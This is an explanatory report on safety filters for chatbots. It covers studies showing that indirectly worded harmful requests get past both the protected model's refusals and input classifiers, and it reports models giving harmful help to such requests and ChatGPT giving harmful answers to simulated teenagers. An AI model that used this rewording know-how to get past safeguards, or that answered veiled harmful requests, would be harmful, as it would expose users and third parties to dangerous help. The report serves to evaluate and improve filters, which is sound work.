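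Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, suspect that general harmful speech datasets contain implicit hate that annotators missed. Relabelling influential examples and adding new ones raised their F1 score by 12.9 points. If they are right, filters trained on the old labels learned to treat indirectly worded hate as acceptable. Language models that are only prompted also miss much implicit hate. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) reports that such models caught 42 to 59% of hateful posts, while a system of several cooperating agents caught 75%.

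### One request, three wordings

A hate speech dataset can show which posts a classifier misses, but a chatbot operator also needs to know whether the protected model would have answered a request the filter missed. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured both on 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. Each request appears at three levels of explicitness. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version states it in neutral words, and the blunt version spells it out, often mentioning the victim or the illegality.

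One version in each set was the original request, unchanged. A language model wrote the other two under instructions to preserve the goal, the target and the amount of detail. Two language models then checked each set. Both had to agree that all three versions were requests for the same thing, and the average of their explicitness scores had to rise by at least two points out of ten from each version to the next. More than a third of the sets took more than one attempt. Karne started with 714 requests and dropped 67, including 29 that the rewriting model refused to handle, mostly on biological topics.

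One of the two checking models had also written the new versions, so the human check is stronger evidence. Two people ranked 100 sets without seeing the labels. They judged that the versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of sets, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. They reproduced the full order in only 38% and 33%, mostly because they ranked the direct version above the blunt one. Comparisons with the indirect level are therefore reliable, but the difference between direct and blunt is less certain.

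The protected model was Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google. Karne sampled eight replies to each form of a request and counted the request as answered in that form if at least one reply gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 12 requests in blunt form, 71 in direct form and 340 in indirect form. It refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in at least one softer form.

### What the filters caught

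Karne tested four filters that read the request as text: Llama Guard 3 from Meta, Qwen3Guard from Alibaba, gpt-oss-safeguard from OpenAI, and WildGuard, an academic project. Three others read the protected model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the request. Two of these are probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations. The third, Latent Guard, compares a request's activations with those of typical harmful and harmless prompts. Karne set each filter's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, and used the same threshold for all three levels.

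The table gives recall separately for requests that Gemma refused and requests that it answered. The last column shows the number of requests, out of 344, for which the filter passed a version that Gemma answered.

| | Blunt, all | Direct, refused | Direct, answered | Indirect, refused | Indirect, answered | Passed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 83% | 35% | 26% | 4% | 321 |
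| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 91% | 69% | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 99% | 89% | 73% | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 76% | 78% | 39% | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 94% | 84% | 35% | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 99% | 97% | 68% | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 87% | 78% | 28% | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every filter caught a smaller share of the requests that Gemma answered than of those that Gemma refused. The gap was smallest for gpt-oss-safeguard on indirect requests, where it could be due to chance. On direct requests, however, this filter caught refused requests twice as often as answered ones. At the blunt level, recall was 77 to 100% on refused requests and 17 to 75% on answered ones, though the second range is based on only 12 requests.

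The pattern also held, with smaller gaps, when Karne used Qwen3-32B as the protected model, which answered 482 of the indirect requests. Lower thresholds helped some filters a lot. With its threshold lowered to flag 10% of harmless prompts, WildGuard passes only 39 of the 344 requests instead of 177, but it would also block about 100,000 harmless messages a day on the service that receives a million. At the same 10% rate, the four text filters still passed more than a third of the 344 requests on average.

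### Why a second filter barely helped

Operators often combine filters and block a request if any of them flags it. The best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, let through 108 of the 344 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the pair also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. With its threshold set to flag the same share of harmless prompts, gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through 116 requests.

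Karne had to raise both thresholds to keep the pair's false positive rate at 1%, and the pair then let through 163 requests, slightly more than the single filter. A stack of all seven filters let through 184. When Karne averaged the two filters' scores instead, the pair let through 133, but it was the only one of 21 pairs for which averaging beat the best single filter.

Karne attributes the poor result to shared blind spots, and 15 of the 21 pairs missed the same requests more often than chance would predict. For the best pair, though, the higher thresholds mattered more. If the two filters' misses had been unrelated, the pair would still have passed about 149 requests, only slightly fewer than the single filter's 153. The filters' overlap with the protected model is more damaging, because each filter is weakest on the requests that the model answers.

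An operator can also draw a separate audit sample from messages that the filter passed and the protected model answered, since a request that the model refused produced no harmful reply.

### Bluntness as a sign of harm

The filters flagged the same request more often as its wording became blunter. Length doesn't explain this, because the indirect versions were the longest and the direct ones were the shortest. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had already proposed testing a filter's consistency by scoring paraphrases of the same text. Karne went further and looked for the cause inside the protected model and one of the filters.

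For each request, Karne measured how far Gemma's activations pointed towards those of typical harmful prompts, in standard deviations among harmless prompts. Indirect requests averaged 3.1 when Gemma refused them and 1.2 when it answered. Latent Guard uses the same measure and flags anything above 2.1. Across the 344 requests, the score fell by an average of 3.8 between the blunt version and the softest one that Gemma answered. The softer wording that got requests past Gemma's refusal therefore also moved them below the filter's threshold.

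The most direct evidence comes from an experiment on the filter Qwen3Guard. Karne used half of the requests to calculate the average change in the filter's activations from the indirect to the blunt version of a request. Karne then added this change to the activations for indirect requests from the other half, without altering their text. Adding half of the average change raised the share flagged from 26% to 91%, and adding all of it raised the share to 100%. Random changes of the same size had no effect.

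A change calculated only from harmless requests, worded both indirectly and bluntly, worked nearly as well, raising the share to 96%. This is strong evidence that bluntness itself affects the verdict, at least in this filter. But all the test requests were harmful, so bluntness may only strengthen other signs of harm, and the experiment doesn't show that a filter would flag a harmless request merely for being blunt.

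Wording seems to matter at least as much outside chatbots. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) gave simulated kitchen robots ordinary tasks with harmful reasons attached. Three text filters flagged 92 to 98% of the instructions when the reason was stated bluntly and 0 to 6% when it was implied. The robot models in the study can't refuse, and one of them carried out the harmful tasks as reliably as harmless ones.

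### Does benchmark recall measure protection?

Developers usually report a filter's recall on a benchmark of harmful requests. A reader who infers from 99% recall that the filter prevents 99% of the harm is relying on several assumptions.

Using benchmark results to judge a deployed filter assumes that harmful requests in real traffic resemble those in the benchmark. Of the 647 requests in Karne's study, 335 were blunt in their original wording, 298 were direct and only 14 were indirect. Nobody knows the proportions in live traffic, but people who want an answer have a reason to try softer wording after a refusal.

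Gemma, the protected model, answered only 60 of the 647 requests in their original wording, so most of the filter's catches stopped requests that Gemma would have refused anyway. The table shows that the filter performs differently on answered and refused requests, so its overall catch rate doesn't measure how well it stops the requests that Gemma would answer.

What a filter adds to the model's own refusals is therefore

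added protection = share of harmful requests the model answers × recall on those requests

Qwen3Guard's benchmark recall was 99% on blunt requests, but it prevented only nine harmful answers because Gemma itself refused 635 of the 647 requests. On indirect requests, Qwen3Guard's recall fell to 40%, yet it prevented about 88 harmful answers and let about 252 through.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared filters with the refusals of 15 models on 2,248 reworded requests. The typical model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. With thresholds set to match that false-alarm rate, Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful requests and Llama Guard 3 about 40%. Llama Guard 3 was the weakest filter in Karne's study, so the ranking depends on the type of rewording. Here it caught only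 19% of the harmful requests that the models answered, so adding it would raise the share stopped from 32% to about 45%.

That figure probably overstates the harm prevented. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as an answer if it contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. In an audit of 135 such replies to harmful requests, only 13 gave harmful help. Karne used a language model to judge the replies, and two people who checked 300 of its verdicts found it was more likely to undercount harmful answers.

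The remaining assumption is that no later check stops a harmful reply. Karne's filters checked only the request, but *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that most production systems also filter the reply. A veiled request may get an openly harmful answer, which an output filter is more likely to catch. The counts of passed requests therefore measure the weakness of input filters and may overstate how much harmful content gets through a system that also filters replies.

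### Is an indirect request a milder one?

Karne graded the answers to the 344 indirect requests against the blunter originals to test whether Gemma was responding to a milder request. If it was, the model may have been right to answer and the filter right to pass the request. Two automated graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful for 297 of the requests (86%). Two people read 200 of the answers, and each judged at least 97% of them to be usable help with the original request. This counters the claim that Gemma was responding to a milder request, although the two readers judged only whether an answer gave the user what the original asked for, not how much damage it could do.

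Gemma may answer the milder requests at each level while the filters flag the severe ones. Karne therefore compared requests within eight categories of harm. In every category, the four text filters' average recall was higher on requests Gemma refused than on those it answered, although requests within a category can still differ in severity.

In the robot study, people recognised the harmful purpose in 82% of the implied cases, while the filters flagged at most 6%. People's judgement was not perfect, since they also saw harm in 10% of the harmless instructions, but these results suggest that implied harm is usually clear enough for an unflagged case to count as a miss.

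The objection is stronger when it concerns traffic as a whole, because a real user who sets a request in a story may well be a novelist. A filter could therefore be right on average to give indirect requests lower scores. How much benefit of the doubt to give such a user is a policy decision that sometimes depends on who is asking. But a filter needn't treat all indirect wording alike if the text contains enough information to separate harmful from harmless requests. Karne's training experiment tested whether a filter can learn to separate them.

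### Training on matched wording

Karne trained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the 647 requests and tested it on the other 197, of which Gemma answered 105 in indirect form. Karne reset the threshold for each version of the filter so that it flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The table shows how much harmful content the filter caught and how many harmless requests it blocked after training on each set. "Persuasive" refers to outside test requests that wrap a harmful aim in an argument, such as an appeal to expert authority. The last column covers harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process.

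| Training data | Indirect harmful, caught | Persuasive harmful, caught | Indirect harmless, blocked | Alarming but harmless, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original filter) | 24% | 8% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in original wording, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 12% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests at all three levels, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 58% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
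| Harmful and harmless requests at all three levels | 89% | 36% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus hard negatives | 91% | 4% | about 2% | 8.3% |

When only the harmful training requests were written in all three wordings, the filter caught nearly all the indirect ones but also learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm, blocking 16.1% of harmless indirect requests. Rewriting the harmless prompts in the same three ways removed most of these over-blocks, with recall at 89%. Indirect wording then appeared equally often under both labels, as group names do in ToxiGen, so it no longer helped the filter predict the label.

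Developers commonly reduce over-blocking by adding hard negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 from a public benchmark, many of them indirect requests on sensitive subjects. The filter still caught indirect requests like those it had trained on, but its recall on persuasive requests fell from 36% to 4%. Without the matched wordings to offset them, the hard negatives cut recall on indirect harmful requests from 42% to about 4%. The filter had learned to treat indirect phrasing on a sensitive subject as a sign that a request is safe.

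The repaired filter also blocked far more harmless requests that contained alarming words. Karne roughly halved that rate, to 4.8%, by adding such requests at all three levels and penalising the filter for changing its earlier scores on harmless text. Recall on indirect requests stayed at 88%, but recall on persuasive ones dropped to 23%.

The same rewriting process produced both the training and the test requests, so 89% may be too optimistic for real users' wording. Across 24 outside sets of harmful requests, training raised the filter's average recall from 44% to 55%. Lowering the original filter's threshold so that it flags 2% of ordinary harmless prompts instead of 1% raises recall on those sets almost as much, to 53%. But on the study's own indirect requests, the original filter catches only 68% even when it flags 10% of harmless prompts.

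## Harm that depends on context

Training on matched wording can teach a filter to recognise an implied aim because the evidence for that aim is in the message. When harm depends on context, the evidence is outside the message. "How many of these can I take at once?" is an ordinary question from someone who has just been asking about vitamins, but it signals an emergency if the person has just said they want to die. A filter that is given only the question will score it the same in both conversations, so any threshold produces an error in one of them.

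The deciding fact isn't always in an earlier turn:

| The verdict depends on | Example | What the filter needs |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier turns | A question about doses after a statement of suicidal intent | The conversation so far |
| The user's age or state | A strict diet plan for an adult or for a 13-year-old | Account data, or what the user has disclosed |
| The audience | A slur that members of a group use among themselves, or that a stranger directs at them | Who will read the post |
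| Language and place | A colloquial word for a dangerous symptom | Training data and policy for that language and region |
| A pattern across conversations | One advertising reply, or the same reply under 500 posts | The account's history |

Reading more of the conversation is enough only for the first kind, and sometimes for the second.

Blocking is often the wrong response to a person at risk. Operators also use classifiers to add crisis resources, apply a stricter policy or alert a parent. In these uses, a miss is a conversation that should have triggered one of these responses but didn't.

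### How often context changes a label

In an early study, *Toxicity Detection* (2020), Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues gave 250 random comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two separate groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the discussion title and the previous comment in the thread. Three workers in each group judged whether each comment was toxic, and their average decided the label. The two groups' labels differed for 13 comments (5.2%), of which nine were labeled toxic only when workers saw the context and four only when they didn't.

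The researchers call this a small but significant subset, but it is much larger relative to the number of toxic comments. The group with context labelled 16 comments toxic, and the group without context had labelled nine of those harmless. A filter that perfectly reproduced the labels of the group without context would therefore catch seven of those 16 comments, a recall of 44%.

With only sixteen comments, the share that looked harmless on their own could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters. Some of the 13 changes may also be ordinary disagreement between groups, since no third group relabelled the comments without context to measure it. The workers who saw the parent comment also had to say whether it was more or less toxic than the reply, which may have made them look harder for toxicity.

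A larger experiment supports this. Pavlopoulos and colleagues had workers label 10,000 comments without context and 10,000 others with it. The workers marked 59 of the first set as toxic and 151 of the second. If the two random samples were alike, workers would have marked at least 92 of the 151 toxic comments (61%) as harmless without context.

Audits can also miss harm that depends on context. If an operator had shown labellers only single messages, the audit would have estimated a prevalence of 0.6% here instead of 1.5%. Like the filter, the labellers would have lacked the context, so they would have approved most of the context-dependent misses.

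### Why classifiers seemed not to benefit

The same researchers tested whether including the parent comment improves classifiers. They measured performance by ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Google's Perspective went from 79.3% to 81.9% when they added the parent comment to the reply, and a language model trained on 100,000 other comments went from 78.1% to 81.7%. Neither gain was statistically significant. Classifiers built to use the parent comment showed no consistent gain either.

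Pavlopoulos and colleagues suggest that context-sensitive comments were too rare for the classifiers to learn from or to affect the test scores much. Each round also tested on only a fifth of the 10,000 comments labelled in context, and only about 30 of those 2,000 were toxic. A classifier could have judged several more context-dependent comments correctly without clearly changing the average score.

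A follow-up, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), supports this explanation. It tested Perspective with and without the parent comment on sets of posts whose labels depended increasingly on context. The error was higher on the context-sensitive posts, and adding the parent comment may show a benefit only on those posts. An operator who tests a conversation-level filter on a random sample of traffic could therefore conclude that context is useless. A better test uses pairs of conversations that end in the same message but need different verdicts. A filter that reads only the last message gets exactly one conversation in each pair right.

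The categories that Bluesky leaves mostly to human moderators are also the ones that depend most on conversation. Singh and colleagues found that posts starting a thread received over 90% of the pornography labels, while replies received 96% of the "rude" labels and 79% of the threat labels.

### One message, one exchange or the whole conversation

The amount of text a filter reads affects its cost and how soon it can act. The table is based on a conversation of 20 exchanges, or 40 messages of equal length.

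| What the filter reads | Messages processed | When it can act | What it tends to get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each message alone | 40 | Before the model replies | Anything that depends on another message |
| Each request with its reply | 40 | Once there is a reply to read | Links between exchanges |
| The whole conversation, after every exchange | 420 | Once there is a reply to read | One misread early turn can affect every later verdict |
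| The whole conversation, after every fifth exchange | 100 | Up to four exchanges late | Harm between checks gets through |

If a filter rereads the whole conversation after each exchange, its total work grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. Over 200 exchanges, it would process 40,200 messages instead of 400. Storing its computations for earlier messages can avoid much of this work, but that takes memory, and the work per message still grows as the conversation gets longer.

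Running a lightweight filter first, and a more compute-intensive one only on what the first flags, also saves compute, as in Anthropic's two-stage design. This works less well for context-dependent harm. If the first stage checks single messages, it will pass "How many of these can I take at once?" and the second stage will never run. The first stage needs at least a short record of the earlier messages.

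False alarms add up in long conversations, however much of the conversation the filter reads. If a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges, and its errors are independent, about 2% of harmless 20-exchange conversations will contain a false alarm, as will 18% of those with 200 exchanges. The people who use a chatbot most would therefore encounter false alarms far more often than the filter's false positive rate suggests. Context can also prevent false alarms, as with the four Wikipedia comments that looked toxic only when read on their own.

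A health chatbot in India shows that a filter can gain a lot from reading just one reply. *MATRI* (Jha, Jain et al., 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about pregnancy and newborns over WhatsApp in English, Hindi and Assamese. Its safety check answers dangerous cases with advice that experts wrote in advance. The check first looks for signs of how far along the pregnancy is, or whether the baby has been born, because the same symptom can need a different response at each stage. If a message passes, the system drafts a reply and checks whether the draft indicates a higher risk than the message did.

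The project's partners wrote 150 patient profiles with known severity, and the researchers tested the system with queries based on them in each language, 450 in all. The full system recognised 239 of the 270 cases that needed care, a recall of 88.5%. The check on the incoming message triggered only 103 of the system's 263 escalations, and the check on the draft triggered the other 160. Even if all 103 were correct, the first check alone would have had a recall of only 38%. Checking the draft probably helps because the model writes it with access to medical guidelines, so the draft may state explicitly a danger that the user described only vaguely.

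The drawbacks were a wait for the draft and a false positive rate of 13.3%. That false positive rate may be acceptable when a wrongly flagged message leads to advising a pregnant woman to see a doctor. At the same rate, a general chatbot with a million messages a day would interrupt more than 130,000 harmless ones.

The results also differed by language. The system missed no immediate emergencies in English, one in Hindi and three in Assamese. These numbers are too small to rank the languages, but a single recall figure for all three would have hidden the possible difference. The system used a prepared reply for 17 of 781 real questions, and experts judged 15 of those 17 cases correct. They reviewed only flagged cases, so their review doesn't measure how many the system missed.

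### Adding up risk over turns

A filter can also carry a running estimate of risk from one turn to the next. The rule for doing this exactly comes from probability theory:

new odds = old odds × P(message | emergency, earlier turns) ÷ P(message | no emergency, earlier turns)

The odds are the probability of an emergency divided by the probability that there is none. The fraction is how likely the message is in a conversation with an emergency, divided by how likely it is in one without. The estimated risk rises if the fraction is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

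How strongly the question about how many to take indicates an emergency depends on the earlier conversation. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an emergency, and a statement of suicidal intent is 300 times as likely in an emergency as elsewhere. After such a statement, the probability of an emergency is 23%. If the question is ten times as likely in an emergency at that point, it raises the probability to 75%. After a talk about vitamins, the same question might be equally likely either way. If mentioning vitamins has already halved the odds of an emergency, the probability is 0.05% both before and after the question.

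A simpler filter scores each message separately and multiplies the ratios, so it has to give the question the same ratio in every conversation, for example 3. The estimate for the emergency then reaches only 47%, which a filter with a 50% threshold would miss, while the estimate after the talk about vitamins triples to 0.15%. Combining separate scores carries forward the evidence that something worrying happened, but the filter has to read the messages together to identify what "these" refers to.

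Separate scores are still useful because they are cheap. A common way to combine them is a running total that fades:

R(t) = λ × R(t − 1) + s(t)

Here s(t) is the score of the newest message, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the old total that carries over. With λ at 0.8, five messages in a row that each score 0.3 raise the total from 0 to just over 1. A filter that acts when the total reaches 1 will catch this build-up, while a filter that acts only on single messages scoring above 0.8 would pass all five.

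λ determines what kind of error the filter makes. At 0.8, a statement of suicidal intent that scored 0.7 contributes less than 0.08 to the total ten messages later, so it barely affects the result when the user asks about pills. If λ is 1, nothing fades, but harmless messages that score 0.05 each will reach the threshold after 20 turns. An operator can combine a fading total with a flag that certain statements set for the rest of the conversation, but then someone who mentions suicide while discussing a novel may get a stricter filter for the next hour.

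### Tests with simulated teenagers

The right verdict on many requests depends on the user's age, and outside groups have tested whether ChatGPT takes it into account. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes it as a bundle of classifiers, prompts, settings and interface changes that take effect when OpenAI knows or suspects that the account holder is between 13 and 17. The institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, ran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts before and after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis support in more than one in four cases where the testers thought it should have.

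The Center for Countering Digital Hate (renamed the Center for Countering Digital Harm in 2026) ran a smaller test in October and published it in November as *Safety Not Found*. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes the design most fully. The researchers set up four free accounts for 13-year-olds, one each in the US, the UK, Ireland and Canada. From each account they asked the same 30 questions, split evenly among eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm. They judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful, including half of those on eating disorders.

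Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026) reports that an answer counted as harmful if it contained instructions, encouragement or other information that could enable the behaviour, or if it presented the behaviour as positive or normal. An answer that gave such information counted as harmful even if it included warnings or crisis resources. Brinsa paraphrases OpenAI as objecting that testers don't use this method consistently across AI products. The company was still examining the results.

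The 41% is a share of answers to deliberately difficult questions, so it doesn't measure how often real teenagers get harmful answers. It is also less precise than a sample of 120 answers would normally be, because each question appears four times. The margin of error is about 9 percentage points if the four answers to a question are independent, and about 18 if they are always alike. All four accounts belonged to supposed 13-year-olds, so the test doesn't show whether ChatGPT would have answered an adult differently. Every question opened a new conversation, so the test didn't cover long conversations.

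In an earlier test, the same group classified more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT responses as dangerous, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. The lower share in 2026 isn't good evidence of progress, because different questions or a different definition of harm could also have lowered it.

### Why some parents got no alert

Both groups also tested whether ChatGPT alerts parents who have linked their account to their child's. Brinsa explains that the system looks for signs that a teenager might hurt themselves, and that trained reviewers then decide whether to contact the parent. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an alert is missing because the classifier missed the signs or because a reviewer decided not to send one.

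In the October test, the British and Irish parent accounts received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian accounts still had no warning at least five days after the test ended. None of the four accounts received an alert about eating disorders or substance abuse.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports the group's summary that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. That summary is fair if every worrying conversation needs its own alert. If one alert is enough to get a parent involved, the system failed for two of the four parents.

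By contrast, testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts without triggering an alert. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts. The institute suggests that the system responds to accumulated history rather than to the severity of what a teenager says. If so, it would work like a running total with a high threshold, which can be slow to react to a single grave statement.

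In ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI offers another explanation, that most of the testing may have begun and ended before the parental controls were fully active. This would also explain why only older accounts produced alerts, since their controls had more time to become active. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, so it has no obvious reason to be harsh.

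The October test helps to separate the two explanations. The researchers had left the linked accounts alone for at least a day, and two of them produced alerts within minutes, so alerts don't always require weeks of history. Two others produced none, and a delay in activation can explain that only if the delay sometimes lasts longer than a day. Because the test used only one account per country, the difference could come from the region, the reviewers or chance. Repeating the test on several accounts in each country, while varying the waiting time and the amount of earlier conversation separately, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

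### When more context does not help

The Wikipedia labels and the Indian chatbot both suggest that context reduces misses. One objection is that a long input dilutes the signal, since a single alarming sentence is half of a two-sentence message but a tiny part of a 200-turn conversation. People have this problem too. In preliminary tests, Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that labellers who saw more of the earlier comments tended to ignore the context completely. This is one reason the researchers settled on showing a single parent comment.

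Common Sense Media concluded in an earlier assessment that ChatGPT "becomes less safe during extended conversations" with teenagers. The assessment covered the whole product, so the decline could come from the protected model rather than from a filter, and the two need different repairs. An operator can test the filter separately by adding more and more harmless turns before harmful exchanges and measuring recall at each length. If recall falls, a filter that reads the latest exchange and a short summary of earlier risks may do better than one that reads everything.

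Context might also make labels less reliable, because people have more to interpret. The Wikipedia study found little sign of this. Agreement between labellers was 0.72 without context and 0.70 with it, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The comparison covers only 123 comments, each with one parent comment, so disagreement could still grow with longer conversations. The Bluesky auditors agreed less on replies, which they judged without the surrounding conversation, than on posts that start a thread. This suggests that missing context can also lower agreement. Labellers can also agree on the wrong label when they all lack the same context. For example, if none of them sees the statement of suicidal intent, they will all agree that the question about pills is harmless.

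The hardest problem is that much of the context is what users say about themselves, which the filter can't verify. A user who asks about lethal doses may claim to be a nurse. If the filter relaxes its policy for nurses, anyone can get the relaxed policy by claiming to be one, and the extra context then causes the filter to miss more harmful content.

An operator can act without proof on claims that call for a stricter policy, while requiring evidence for claims that would loosen it. Few people gain anything by falsely telling a chatbot that they are 13 or in danger, and the usual harm from believing them is an over-block.

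ChatGPT doesn't seem to apply this rule to age. OpenAI estimates a user's age from several signals, including the stated age, the topics of conversation and when the account is active. But when the Youth AI Safety Institute registered accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT that the user was 13, the chatbot acknowledged the age but the accounts never switched to the teen version, even after many days. Switching the accounts based on the user's statement would have protected a real 13-year-old using one, but it would also have restricted some adults who were joking or writing in character.

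## What drift is and what causes it

The misses described so far can occur even if nothing changes after launch, and drift adds to them. A filter that caught 80% of harmful messages in spring may catch only 65% in autumn, even though nobody has changed it, because users write differently, the company has rewritten its policy, or the protected model has a new version. The repair depends on the cause. For example, retraining on new slang won't fix a threshold that is too high or too low after a model update.

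### Three quantities that can change

Statistical definitions of drift use x for a message and y for its correct verdict, which is 1 if the message violates the policy and 0 if it doesn't. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, define drift as any change over time in p(x, y), the probability of each combination of message and verdict. This probability is a product:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

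Here p(x) is how often users send a given message, and p(y | x) is how likely that message is to be a violation. Together they determine p(y), the overall share of violations and harmless messages. Any of the three can change:

| Name | What changes | Example for a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) | Users take up new slang or a new topic |
| Label shift | p(y) | Threats become more common after an election |
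| Concept shift | p(y \| x) | A new policy forbids a message that the old one allowed |

Lu and colleagues call all of these concept drift, while *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of educational software, uses the term only for a change in p(y | x).

A change in p(x) alone leaves every correct verdict as it was, so Lu and colleagues also call it "virtual" drift. It can still harm a filter that handles some messages better than others, because recall is an average:

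recall = Σ (share of harmful messages of each kind × recall on that kind)

Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful messages in familiar wording and 40% of those in new slang. Its recall falls from 80% to 65% as the share of harmful messages that use the slang rises from a fifth to a half.

Label shift doesn't affect recall or the false positive rate, as long as the kinds of harmful messages stay the same. If the number of harmful messages in the earlier example doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 a day, misses would double from 200 to 400, but precision would rise from 7.4% to 13.8%. An operator who watched only precision would think the filter had improved.

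Drift also varies in speed. A policy can change overnight, while slang spreads over months. Some changes recur, such as questions about cheating during exam season, and the operator may be able to reuse what worked last time.

### Have filters got worse at recognising newer hate speech?

*HALTT* (2026), which presents a historical dictionary of hateful terms, cites studies that found classifiers performed much worse on posts from long before or after their training period. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models for this decline on 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Fifteen of the models had a lower F1 score on hateful posts from 2022 than on those from 2017. GPT-4o, the best of them, fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The researchers suspect that models rely on old associations, such as "gammon" as a kind of ham, and overlook newer ones, such as its use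 as a political insult.

However, much of the decline looks like label shift. The published scores imply that about half of the 2017 posts were hateful, but only about 30% of the 2022 posts. When hate is rarer, a filter with the same recall and false positive rate has lower precision and therefore a lower F1 score. Recall calculated from the published scores was steady for two of the filters. GPT-4o caught about 80% of the hateful posts in both years, and Google's Perspective about 35%. Recall for FLAN-T5-xl, an open Google model, fell from about 73% to 66%, but that could be chance because there were only about 60 hateful posts from 2017.

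A second experiment gives better evidence that new words cause errors. Di Bonaventura and colleagues used 341 pairs of sentences in which the second sentence replaces one word of the first with a recently coined synonym. Both sentences should be judged the same way, so a model that judges them differently must be wrong about one. Six of the 20 models did this in 11 to 16% of pairs, and Perspective did it in 3%. A model's rank on four standard hate speech benchmarks didn't predict its rank in either experiment.

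### Users who adapt and models that change

Users react to being blocked, so the filter itself changes the traffic it receives, which the three-part scheme does not account for. Suppose 1,000 people a day each send one harmful message and the filter blocks 800. If 400 of those people try again in indirect wording, of which the filter catches only 40%, another 240 get through. Recall over all 1,400 attempts is then 69%, and 440 people get past the filter instead of 200. Their aims haven't changed, but more of the harmful traffic now uses wording that the filter handles badly. This is partly why fixed detectors of jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safety training) go out of date. In *JailbreaksOverTime* by Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), one detector's miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months.

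An update to the protected model can increase harm even if the filter's recall stays the same. Qwen3-32B, for example, answered more of Karne's indirect requests than Gemma did. If an operator replaced Gemma with Qwen3-32B, the input filter's recall on those requests would not change, but more of the requests it missed would get a harmful answer. A filter that checks replies also has to handle the new model's writing style.

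### A detector that failed from the start

Some filters do badly in use because their training data never resembled the traffic. This mismatch exists from launch, but it can look like drift if the team's only earlier figures come from a test on the training source. Zhang and Ren (2025) describe such a case at IBM in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*. They trained a self-harm detector on Reddit posts, taking examples of self-harm from a forum about suicidal thoughts and harmless examples from a forum for teenagers. The detector missed 4% of self-harm content in other posts from the same forums, but 64% of it in 20,000 items from internal chatbot logs, which five people had labelled unanimously.

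The percentages imply that only 89 of the 20,000 items were about self-harm and that the detector caught 32 of them. Precision also fell, from 98% to 30%. Label shift is enough to explain the fall in precision, but it can't explain the fall in recall. Self-harm made up about half of the Reddit test set and 0.4% of the logs. At 0.4% prevalence, the detector's original error rates would have given a precision of about 20%.

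Zhang and Ren ran five experiments to find the cause and a remedy. They first had a paraphrasing model rewrite the Reddit test posts, which raised the miss rate from 4% to 30%. They then used an automatic measure to score how close each paraphrase was in meaning to the original post, and more than 98% scored above 0.8 out of 1. They conclude that the detector missed more posts because the text was machine-written. But one of their examples scores 0.91 even though the paraphrase leaves out more than half of the post, including "I feel alone". Some of the misses may therefore come from lost content.

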